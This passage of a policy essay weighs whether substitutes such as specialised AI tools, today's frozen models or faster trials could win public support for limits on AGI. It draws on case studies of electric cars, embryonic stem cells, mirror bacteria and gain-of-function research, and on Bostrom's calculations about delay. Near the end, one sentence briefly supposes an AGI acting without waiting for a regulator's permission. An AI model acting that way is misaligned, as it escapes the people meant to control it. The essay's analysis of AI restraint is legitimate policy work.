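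The substitutes had not become worse in the meantime. Republican legislators needed savings to pay for tax cuts, and Trump had campaigned against the credits. A legislator who defended a local battery factory risked angering both the president and voters who saw the subsidies as a Democratic cause. The carbon capture credit had support from oil companies, an older and better-organised industry. The new industries had had only three years to organise, and many of the planned factories had not opened, so the promised jobs gave few voters a reason to complain.

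Rivalry with China did not save the subsidies either, although supporters of the 2022 law had promised it would reduce dependence on Chinese batteries and solar panels. The 2025 law pursued the same aim by denying several of the remaining credits to projects with close ties to Chinese suppliers. Concern about China therefore gave politicians a reason to choose who makes clean energy equipment, which is different from a reason to limit fossil fuels.

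The United States never reached the second stage of the sequence at the national level, so this case mainly shows that the first stage is fragile. California did reach the second stage. After supporting clean energy for decades, it adopted a rule in 2022 that would end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. About a quarter of new cars sold there in 2024 were electric. In June 2025 Congress and the president revoked the federal permission that California needed to enforce the rule, and the state sued. Californians had better access to electric cars than most Americans, but people outside the state had the power to cancel the limit. A state that limited AGI with the support of its own voters could face the same problem.

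### What surveys and experiments add

Too many causes were at work in these cases to show how substitutes affected public opinion. An ideal experiment would give some neighbourhoods cheap electric cars or frequent buses, leave others as they are, and then ask everyone whether they would support a ban on petrol cars. Nobody appears to have done this, though several studies test parts of the idea.

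Montfort and colleagues came close to testing this, but they did not randomly assign the substitute. They surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters just before a referendum on a climate law in June 2021. Each voter rated four pairs of policy packages with randomly varied taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights. They compared these ratings with whether earlier policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced the voter, and with how many charging stations the voter's municipality had for its size.

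Voters who said the earlier policies had influenced them were more supportive of carbon prices in all sectors. Those with more charging stations nearby were more supportive of carbon prices in transport but not in other sectors, as one would expect if the substitute mattered because it reduced what drivers would lose. But people who care about the climate may choose to live where there are more chargers, or be quicker to say a policy influenced them. Montfort and colleagues adjusted for politics, education and other differences, and found that the link between earlier policies and support was stronger among right-leaning voters, who are usually less supportive of carbon taxes. This makes it less likely that general enthusiasm for climate policy explains all of the results, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

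In the referendum, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected the law, which would have raised charges on fuel and flights. Two years later, 59 per cent accepted a climate law that offered money for replacing old heating systems and contained no new taxes or bans. Voters were evidently more willing to accept subsidies for alternatives than limits on fossil fuels, and support for the subsidies does not guarantee support for the limits.

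A survey of more than 3,000 Germans suggests that alternatives can reduce resistance to restrictions on daily life. Katrin Schmelz and Sam Bowles asked about mandatory climate policies for a study in *Nature Sustainability*, which The Independent reported in *Forcing lifestyle changes could weaken support for climate action, study finds*. Measures such as banning cars from city centres met strong resistance, even among people who already tried to live sustainably. The negative response to climate mandates, an example of reactance, was 52 per cent greater than to Covid-19 rules. Respondents objected less to limits on short flights than to car bans, and the researchers think this may be because Germans can take a train instead of flying.

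That explanation is plausible but untested. Most people in Germany also drive far more often than they take domestic flights, so a limit on short flights would take less away from them than a limit on driving, even if there were no trains. An experiment could separate the two explanations by describing the same flight limit to everyone and telling a random half that a fast, cheap train served the route. The study also found less resistance when people believed a policy would work and did not feel that it restricted their freedom. A substitute makes a policy feel less restrictive only if people see it as a real choice.

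In *Prices or bans*, Andor, Eßer and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 Germans to choose between charges and bans to reduce city traffic and sugary drink consumption. The traffic charge was a toll that rose from €2 to €10 per trip, and the ban either restricted driving by licence plate or made the city centre largely car-free. Only 10 per cent of respondents always preferred the same type of policy. Stricter bans were not always less popular than milder ones, and telling people that charges are effective increased support for them.

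Andor and colleagues did not vary the quality of public transport, so they could not test whether a better bus service makes people accept a ban. They also told respondents to assume the government had already chosen the goal. People who tend to resent pressure were less likely to support the goal, but this trait barely predicted whether they preferred a ban or a charge. Replacing a ban on AGI with a fee or a licence might therefore do little to win over people who resent any limit.

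Stronger arguments about harm may not make up for the lack of a substitute. *The role and limits of strategic framing for promoting sustainable consumption* (Fesenfeld, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 9,750 people in China, Germany and the United States in early 2018. Half were asked about meat and fish, the other half about cars that run on fossil fuels. Within each half, randomly assigned groups read about damage to animals or wildlife, the global climate, the local environment or personal health, while a control group read an unrelated text. None of the messages offered plant-based food, electric cars or any other substitute.

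The health message made people in all three countries more concerned about eating meat and fish, but no message had a robust effect on support for policies to reduce either. Some messages seemed to help in standard analyses; for example, all four raised Chinese support for policies on meat and fish by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations. These effects disappeared under a stricter statistical method that shrinks weak estimates to zero, which could also have removed small but real effects. With about 325 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.22 standard deviations or more.

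Fesenfeld and colleagues conclude that governments should combine burdensome restrictions with clear benefits instead of relying on better arguments. Experiments with transport policies support this, finding that people accept burdensome measures more readily when they are packaged with helpful ones. This is another reason to put money for medical AI and a limit on AGI into a single bill. But the benefits in a survey package are guaranteed, while governments can withdraw real ones, as Germans who bought electric cars in 2024 found when the subsidy was no longer available.

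Offering a substitute for fossil fuels might persuade many people to support limits on them. *Climate Policy Feasibility across Europe Relies on the Conditional Middle*, a survey of 19,328 people in 13 EU countries in summer 2024, identifies a large group of moderate voters whose support varies across 15 climate measures. These "Conditionals" mostly vote for the main centrist and centre-right parties. Because their support depends on the measure, its design could win them over or put them off.

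### When a substitute leads to a limit

Britain's carbon charge is the clearest success among these cases, and it had two advantages over Europe's car rule. Customers could not tell coal power from the electricity that replaced it, whereas car buyers notice an electric car's price, range and charging time. Many of the companies that lost coal plants also had other power stations to run, but a carmaker with a century of experience in engines may not make the best batteries.

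Medicines found with AI tools would share the first advantage, but companies that depend on general models are in the carmakers' position. This suggests that the tools could lead patients to accept limits on AGI well before those companies do. If China led in specialised tools, they might even make American politicians less willing to give up AGI, just as Chinese electric cars made some European governments more protective of petrol engines.

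The timing of a limit also affects whether it lasts. The EU gave carmakers 12 years to adapt, but they could also use that time to lobby, and legislators began to back away from the rule before it had stopped anyone from buying a petrol car. Britain's charge took effect when gas plants were ready to replace coal, so power companies adapted within a few years and had little coal power left to defend. A limit on AGI that depends on tools improving by some distant date would face the same risk as the car rule.

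Cheap substitutes can also make a limit unnecessary, as they nearly did for the last British coal plants. Solar and wind power keep some coal in the ground wherever they are the cheapest choice, even without a ban. AI tools would make a limit on AGI unnecessary only if they made AGI unprofitable to build.

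## Did alternative routes to cures change support for limits on contested biology?

Governments limited refrigerants, coal power and petrol cars when these were already in everyday use. AGI is still a research goal, and its supporters defend it by pointing to the cures it might bring. In this respect it is more like three disputed areas of biology: stem cells from human embryos, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In all three, people who wanted limits argued that patients could get the benefits another way.

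### A substitute for embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can become almost any type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to replace damaged cells and so treat diabetes, Parkinson's disease and other illnesses. But to obtain the stem cells, researchers destroyed embryos in the first week of development, which many Americans regarded as taking a human life.

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Companies, charities and states could still pay for new ones, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Bush also offered a substitute in his speech, saying that the government would spend $250 million that year on research with stem cells from adults, umbilical cords, placentas and animals, which did not raise the same moral problem.

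People who heard this offer were more likely to support the limits. A Gallup poll found that 73 per cent of those who had watched the speech backed the decision, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not. Much of the gap arises because 32 per cent of non-watchers had no opinion; among those who had one, support was about 59 per cent. Bush's admirers were also more likely to watch, and his speech contained moral arguments as well as the offer, so the poll cannot show that the offer persuaded anyone.

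In May 2005 the House of Representatives voted to fund research on stem cells from surplus embryos at fertility clinics. Gallup's *Americans OK With Using Embryos in Medical Research* reports that Bush threatened a veto because the bill would cross "a critical ethical line". On 18 July 2006 the Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 37. It also voted 100 to 0 for a second bill, which would fund ways of making similar cells without destroying embryos. The second bill then failed in the House, where it got 273 votes to 154 but needed a two-thirds majority under a fast-track procedure. Some supporters of embryonic research saw the second bill as political cover for Bush's veto of the first, which he issued on 19 July.

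All 63 senators who voted to widen embryonic research also voted for the alternatives. They did not have to choose, so they had no reason to treat one as a replacement for the other. If AI tools and AGI were put to separate votes, legislators could likewise support both.

In November 2007, research groups in Japan and the United States reported a substitute for embryonic stem cells. They had turned ordinary adult human cells into cells much like embryonic ones, called induced pluripotent stem cells. The President's Council on Bioethics judged them "ethically unproblematic and acceptable for use in humans", according to Aalto-Setälä, Conklin and Lo (2009), in *Obtaining Consent for Future Research with Induced Pluripotent Cells*, and the government did not limit funding for them. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* notes that some people expected the dispute over embryos to disappear.

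Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist who had served on the council, said the discovery vindicated Bush. James Thomson, who led the American group, disagreed. He and Alan Leshner, who headed a large scientific association, wrote in the Washington Post that researchers still needed embryonic cells. Thomson had been the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, in 1998, so he was well placed to compare the two kinds of cell but had an interest in continuing the older work.

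President Obama lifted the 2001 limits in March 2009, 16 months after the discovery. The substitute did not keep the limits in place, though it may have come too late to influence the decision. Obama and his 2008 opponent, John McCain, had both already voted for the embryo bill in 2006.

### Opinion before and after the discovery

Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* has the longest record of public opinion on the issue. Every May since 2002, Gallup has asked Americans whether medical research using stem cells from human embryos is morally acceptable or morally wrong.

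| May of | Morally acceptable | Morally wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 52% | 39% | 13 |
| 2005 | 60% | 33% | 27 |
| 2006 | 61% | 30% | 31 |
| 2007 | 64% | 30% | 34 |
| 2008 | 62% | 30% | 32 |
| 2009 | 57% | 36% | 21 |
| 2010 | 59% | 32% | 27 |
| 2014 | 65% | 27% | 38 |
| 2025 | 63% | 29% | 34 |
| 2026 | 59% | 29% | 30 |

If the substitute had made people readier to give up embryonic research, acceptance should have fallen after its discovery in November 2007. Acceptance averaged 61.7 per cent in the three polls before the discovery and 59.3 per cent in the three after it. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance could explain a difference that small. The sharpest fall came between 2008 and 2009, more than a year after the discovery but only two months after Obama lifted the limits, so some people may have been reacting to him.

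Acceptance of embryonic research rose 12 points in the five years before the discovery, then stopped rising and has averaged 62 per cent since. The substitute may have removed a reason for undecided people to accept the research. But most people who could be persuaded may already have accepted it by then. In 2001, Gallup found that 36 per cent of Americans thought embryos deserved the same protection as human life, and many of them would have objected however promising the cures were.

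The polls also measure a moral judgement, and someone can accept the research while opposing federal money for it. Virginia Commonwealth University asked in a separate series of surveys whether people favoured the research. Nisbet and Markowitz (2014), in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, divided the respondents by their general views of science. Support among the most optimistic group began to slip before the discovery, from a peak of 85 per cent in 2005 to 78 per cent in 2010. Among the most pessimistic, support rose from 27 per cent in 2002 to 51 per cent in 2010.

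The group without firm views on science is the most relevant to AI, since most voters know little about AGI. Its support for embryonic research fell by about 11 points between 2006 and 2008, then rose by about 20 points by 2010. News of the substitute may have caused the fall by making embryos seem unnecessary, but the later rise suggests that any such effect soon wore off. Nisbet and Markowitz suggest that this group's opinions were volatile because it had no settled way of thinking about science.

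Poll results depend heavily on wording. *Stem Cell Research Study 2010* (USCCB, 2010), a poll for the Catholic bishops, found that 38 per cent supported spending "your federal tax dollars" on experiments that destroy live embryos. Four months earlier, Gallup had found that 59 per cent considered embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable. This 21-point gap is much larger than any change that followed the discovery.

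Induced stem cells did not quickly end public interest in the dispute over embryonic research either. In October 2010, Pew Research Center's *Stem Cell Research in the Courts and on the Campaign Trail* described the dispute as a hot topic in several states' election campaigns, while an appeals court considered a ruling against federal funding. The dispute became much quieter in later years. Induced cells probably helped, because many scientists switched to them, and *A Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* links these cells to a rapid rise in publications after 2007. But supporters of embryonic research had also regained federal funding and successfully defended it in court, so they had less to campaign for.

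### The substitute returns as an argument

In January 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stopped supporting research on human fetal tissue. In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya cited declining use and the growing availability of "validated alternative technologies". A day later, NIH (2026) asked the public where induced cells and other new methods could replace embryonic stem cells. It also paused approvals of new embryonic cell lines while it considered the answers.

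In April, 17 House members and six senators asked Bhattacharya to end research on embryonic stem cells and use the alternatives (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research*). Scientists objected, as they had in 2007. The International Society for Stem Cell Research warned that the registry pause could disrupt clinical research on neurological and metabolic diseases (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, also asked NIH to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*).

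Induced cells are a better substitute for embryonic cells now than in 2007. According to Gladstone Institutes' *The 2026 Ogawa-Yamanaka Stem Cell Prize Awarded to Jun Takahashi* (2026), they have led to a clinically approved treatment for Parkinson's disease. This progress gave opponents of embryonic research a stronger argument, but they could act on it only because officials were sympathetic. Public opinion had barely moved. Moral acceptance of the research fell four points between 2025 and 2026, within the margin of error, and the share calling it wrong stayed the same.

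This suggests that a substitute for AGI can help people who already favour limits on AGI, even if it changes few minds. Legislators who oppose AGI could cite successful AI tools as a reason to restrict it, provided they are in power when the tools succeed.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses only one form to build its DNA and only one to build its proteins. Mirror versions of these molecules are promising medicines because they last longer in the body and provoke a weaker immune response. A bacterium made entirely of mirror molecules might also escape the immune system and, unlike a medicine, it could multiply.

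In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create mirror bacteria. They included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that no countermeasure was likely to stop their spread. Some of the signatories had previously had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria.

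The scientists also argued that medicine would lose very little without mirror bacteria. The bacteria might one day manufacture mirror molecules, but chemists can make these "through other means". They therefore recommended no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, but proposed blocking a few steps that would bring a complete mirror organism within reach. In the simple model's terms, *h* was enormous, *b* was small and *s* was close to 1.

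Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, develops mirror molecules as treatments for dangerous viruses. In Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025), he points out that better chemical synthesis would make mirror bacteria easier to build but also less useful, because chemists could produce the medicines directly. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where several signatories worked, went further, writing that its staff "can think of no beneficial application" for mirror bacteria that would offset the risks (JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*).

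None of these scientists says they changed their mind because the benefits would be preserved. Adamala and colleagues write that most of them doubted the danger at first and became deeply concerned as they analysed it. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, several signatories describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom who made an exception because of the risks. The danger seems to have motivated them, while the availability of the molecules meant they gave up little by acting on it. Their accounts don't show whether they would have signed if the ban had meant losing a cancer drug.

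The disagreements that followed show more clearly how much the benefits mattered. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist, has been trying since 2016 to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create dangerous mirror organisms but objects to early limits on the research that might lead to them. He argues that a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up drug discovery. He also argues that governments could safely wait to impose limits until someone has assembled an ordinary living cell from its parts, which would be much easier than assembling a mirror one. Kay finds the mirror ribosome a difficult case because it could produce medicines without living mirror bacteria but might be a step towards them.

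Evans (2025) and four colleagues also prefer a series of decision points to a ban, with scientists weighing the dangers of going further against the benefits at each one, according to *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). Scientists thus largely agree about the complete organism, which medicine does not seem to need, and disagree about earlier steps that might have medical uses. We would expect this pattern if support for limits depends on how fully alternatives can replace the restricted work. But the earlier steps are also less dangerous, which would produce the same pattern.

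International bodies have mostly supported the warning. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American foundations have refused to fund such work. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing. A United Nations University brief made the same distinction as the signatories, between mirror molecules, whose risks it called low, and organisms that can reproduce. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, and regulating later.

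In July 2026, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The policy mentions these organisms only in two footnotes, without explanation, so it does not show whether officials considered the preserved medicines. It leaves privately funded work legal.

So far, restraint on mirror life has meant giving up very little. Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group still trying to create mirror organisms and reported estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years. James Smith, one of the signatories, told 80,000 Hours that people think creating mirror life would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. According to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, the US National Science Foundation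 awarded two related grants in 2019 worth nearly $4 million, less than 1 per cent of that cost. The EU and China also funded some work, but no industry depended on it.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Some researchers alter viruses in ways that could help them spread or cause worse disease, hoping to recognise and prepare for natural pandemics. Critics worry that an altered virus could escape. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that safer studies could contribute as much or more to vaccines and treatments. They cited a principle from the Nuremberg Code, a set of research ethics rules, that an experiment on people is justified only if no other method could produce its results.

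Lipsitch and Galvani also estimated the danger. American records suggested that each high-containment laboratory had about a 0.2 per cent chance per year of an accidental infection. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If one in ten such infections led to widespread transmission, the programme would have a nearly 2 per cent chance of starting an outbreak that could become a pandemic.

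Ron Fouchier, who had run some of the best-known experiments, and others in the field rejected both parts of the argument. They said their laboratories took far stronger precautions than average and that safer studies could not show how a whole virus would behave in a living animal. The dispute was partly about what counts as the benefit, because safer studies could well lead to better vaccines but could not answer every question the experimenters were asking.

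The government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014 and ended the pause in 2017, when it introduced a review process. The July 2026 policy is much stricter. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" but allows the development of essential medical products to continue. Agencies may fund work that might be dangerous only if an independent body first concludes that it does not meet the definition.

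The official case for the policy rests more on the danger of the research than on substitutes for it. ASPR (2026), the federal health preparedness agency, describes the forbidden research as having the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". This could mean that safer studies would provide the benefits or that there were few benefits to begin with. The ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, supports oversight but says the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other specialists share this concern. A government can therefore impose a limit while many experts still deny that the substitute is good enough, but it should expect them to keep opposing the limit.

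### Why scientists accepted one limit and fought the others

| | Embryonic stem cells | Mirror organisms | More dangerous viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the benefit the substitute covered | Much of it, but unproven in 2007 | Nearly all the known medical uses | Disputed |
| Who found it good enough | Opponents of embryo research and a federal ethics council | Many scientists in the field, including some who had hoped to create the organisms | Critics of the experiments |
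| Who did not | Many stem-cell researchers | A few researchers, mainly about earlier steps | Many researchers in the field |
| Money already committed | $3 billion from California alone | Small research grants | Established laboratories and programmes |
| What happened to the limit | Lifted in 2009; NIH paused approval of new lines in 2026 | Widely accepted; no federal funding since 2026 | Funding paused from 2014 to 2017; barred in 2026 |

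Scientists accepted the limit on mirror life when the substitute was nearly complete, little money was at stake and people in the field vouched for it. Because these advantages occurred together, three cases cannot show which mattered most. The type of harm also differed between cases. A mirror bacterium could kill the scientist who made it, whereas researchers who did not regard an early embryo as a person saw little harm in using one. Profit helped persuade DuPont to support limits on CFCs, but none of the scientists who signed the mirror-life warning needed that motive.

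Critics fear a similar kind of harm from AGI and mirror life, but in other respects AGI is more like embryonic stem cells. Specialised AI has delivered some results in medicine, but AI researchers disagree about how much of AGI's promise it could fulfil, and companies have committed enormous sums to general models. The stem-cell case suggests that AI researchers will mostly ask for both specialised AI and AGI. Voters who want cures may then side with them, since even a co-inventor of the substitute for embryonic stem cells said in 2007 that it was not enough.

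Support for AI restraint from people who could build AGI would therefore be especially valuable. Kay was a credible witness because he wanted mirror medicines and knew how to make them without mirror bacteria. The closest equivalent in AI would be a scientist who uses AI to find drugs and can explain which results don't require a more general system. That scientist could speak with more authority about one disease than about abundance in general.

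How much a substitute must replace also depends on what is forbidden. Many scientists who would not give up the mirror ribosome were willing to give up mirror bacteria. Some AI researchers may likewise be willing to forgo superintelligence if they can still build AGI. That would help the campaign against superintelligence but not Aguirre's proposal to stop earlier.

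## Can AI short of AGI deliver enough to count as a substitute?

Many stem-cell researchers kept defending research on embryonic cells after 2007 because they doubted that reprogrammed adult cells could do everything embryonic cells did. People who advocate AI tools as a substitute for AGI face the same doubt. What people would lose without AGI depends on what specialised systems can do, what general systems would add, and how long patients would have to wait for those added benefits.

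### A specialised system and a general one

AlphaFold is an example of a specialised system, built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, compares a protein's amino acid sequence with similar sequences from other species. If two positions have tended to change together during evolution, they probably sit close together in the folded protein. The program combines such clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 known structures to predict where the atoms are and estimate how reliable the prediction is. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

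AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, but it cannot choose a disease to study or judge whether blocking a protein would help a patient. A general model is trained on text, computer code and images, and then trained further to carry out long tasks, so it can read the relevant papers, write a program that runs AlphaFold and propose an experiment. Its main advantage is therefore in the work before and after the prediction, which human scientists can also do.

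AlphaFold also depended on unusually good data. Biologists had spent about 50 years measuring protein structures and putting them in a public archive, so DeepMind could check each prediction against a measured structure. No such archive shows which changes in a living brain cause Alzheimer's disease. Advocates would be overpromising if they promised a similar breakthrough for every illness, but they could ask governments to pay for the missing data.

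### What specialised systems have delivered

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 varies a good deal between fields.

| Field | Result | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | AI-supported breast screening in Sweden found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44% | Randomised trial of more than 100,000 women |
| Weather | The European forecasting centre's AI model beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20% | In daily use since February 2025 |
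| Drug discovery | Patients with scarred lungs breathed better on a drug that AI designed | Phase III trial began in July 2026 |
| Protein design | Newly designed proteins protected mice from lethal snake toxins | Animal tests |
| Materials | Microsoft's MatterGen designed a crystal to have a chosen stiffness, and the real sample came within 20% of it | One laboratory sample |

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence on medicine. An AI program scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, which reduced the radiologists' workload. The trial found more cancers, but that does not prove that screening saved more lives, since some of those tumours might never have caused harm. Later results showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, so the lighter workload did not seem to make radiologists miss more.

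The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that no current therapy reverses. Insilico Medicine's software identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on 60 milligrams a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But the trial, published as *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, had only 71 patients in four groups, and the margin of error is about as large as the difference. The Phase III trial that Insilico Medicine (2026) has begun should show much more clearly whether the drug works.

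Some AI tools perform worse in everyday use than expected. Hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

Other tools work well but take a long time to build. Waymo, Google's sister company, spent over a decade teaching cars to drive before it opened its driverless taxi service to the public. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the taxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. If every benefit needs its own decade of work, tools will deliver abundance slowly.

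These results make it believable that tools can find cancers earlier and help design medicines. They do not yet support Aguirre's claim that tools can provide almost everything people want. The audiences in Engagious's tests doubted even much smaller promises.

### What general models add

In 2026 general models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, and solved many other open problems. Only two years earlier, specialised systems had led in some areas of mathematics. In July 2024 two DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, general models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary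 language and within the contest's time limit.

A specialised system might eventually have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Computers can check every step of a formal proof, so a narrow program can practise endlessly. But general models proved it first, and nobody knows how many years the narrow route would have taken.

Specialised systems supplied the protein structures, weather forecasts and scan readings. They would be a poorer substitute for general models in writing software, searching the literature and combining ideas from different fields. These tasks account for much of the growing share of research that AI does.

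The important question for patients is how well general models handle research whose results no computer can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Medical research is similar because no program can verify that a drug will help people.

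The mathematical proofs are therefore weak evidence that general models would find cures much sooner than scientists with good tools. The rejected papers are also weak evidence about AGI, which would by definition match skilled researchers. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research-funding agency ARIA, describes systems that come closer to that level. They form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start again. ARIA sees only early signs of success but thinks such systems could massively speed up discovery.

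### Keeping today's general models

Advocates of restraint could also offer to let people keep existing general models, while stopping anyone from building more capable ones. Keep The Future Human, published in 2025, leans towards this, arguing that people have barely begun to use what existing systems can do. A freeze now would preserve much more capability than one in 2025. Scientists could keep using general models to write code and build specialised tools.

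Voters would probably find a freeze at today's models more credible than tools alone, because they can already try those models on their phones. A freeze should also provoke less reactance, since nobody would lose a product they use. Suppose, in the simple model of support, that tools alone would supply 40 per cent of what a person expects from AGI, and tools plus today's models 60 per cent. With *h* at 40, *b* at 60 and *c* at 10, the downside of restraint is 46 with tools alone and 34 with today's models as well. This person would support a freeze but oppose a limit that left them only tools.

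But a freeze also averts less harm, because it leaves the dangers of today's models in place. If it averted 30 instead of 40, this person would oppose it. Companies could also make a frozen model more capable by giving it better planning software or running more copies of it. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, lifting it could lead to a sudden jump in AI that is more dangerous than steady progress.

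The AI Policy Institute's June survey included a ban only on systems more powerful than today's, which is effectively a freeze. 21 per cent of voters chose it over mandatory standards. Researchers could repeat the question with an added sentence about the models people would keep, and test whether it raises support for the ban more than a sentence about tools does.

### Trials, regulation and the speed of cures

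People would lose less from restraint if something other than intelligence is holding back the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. For example, Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to the candidate drug rentosertib. Human trials began in late 2021, and almost five years later the drug had only just entered Phase III.

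Suppose a typical drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. AI tools short of AGI that halved discovery time would cut the total from 12 years to 10. AGI that made discovery instantaneous would cut it to eight, so patients would get the drug only two years earlier than with the tools.

Proponents of AGI reply that it would shorten drug testing too. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. AGI might also predict which drugs will fail. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and raising that to three in ten would triple the number of new medicines, even if each trial took as long as before.

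A drug meant to prevent dementia would still need years of observation, however clever its designer, and rare side effects show up only in large groups. Better tools short of AGI could also predict which drugs will fail or find stronger ones, though perhaps not as well as AGI.

Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask how drug testing could become faster, rather than stop at the fact that it is slow. Some improvements need no AI. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial took about three months to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among severely ill Covid patients. It did this by enrolling patients at hospitals across the country and keeping procedures very simple. Advocates of restraint could offer faster trials as part of the route to cures without AGI, and this might be more believable than a promise about future software.

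The argument about slow institutions can also work against restraint. If institutions delay the benefits of AGI, they may also delay some of its harms, such as job losses, which would make a limit seem less urgent. Kapoor and colleagues themselves emphasize making society resilient more than slowing AI down. But slow institutions would offer less protection against an AGI that acted without waiting for a regulator's permission.

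### What waiting costs people alive today

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, has made the most detailed case that delaying it would do serious harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths. His calculation includes only people who are already alive.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

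(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 extra years, *p* would have to be below a third.

Bostrom also considers delaying the launch of AGI, and calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best wait is usually less than ten years. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before releasing it fully, because they can learn the most about its safety by studying the actual system.

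The simplest version of his model gives a rule for waiting one more year. Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers *p* by more than

*d*(1 − *p*) − 1/1,400.

The product is the chance of a very long life that people lose by dying during the wait. The small fraction subtracted from it is the value of the extra year everyone else lives before the gamble. The table applies the rule to a 20 per cent risk.

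| Share of people who die in a year | Fall in risk that justifies one more year |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 1.9 points |
| 1.25% (if tools halved it) | 0.9 points |
| 0.76% (the actual rate) | 0.5 points |
| 0.38% (if tools halved the actual rate) | 0.2 points |

Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent comes from spreading deaths evenly, so that one person in 40 dies each year. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so a short delay would lose about a third as many lives per year as his model implies. A delay of several decades would lose many more lives per year, because the people now alive would be older.

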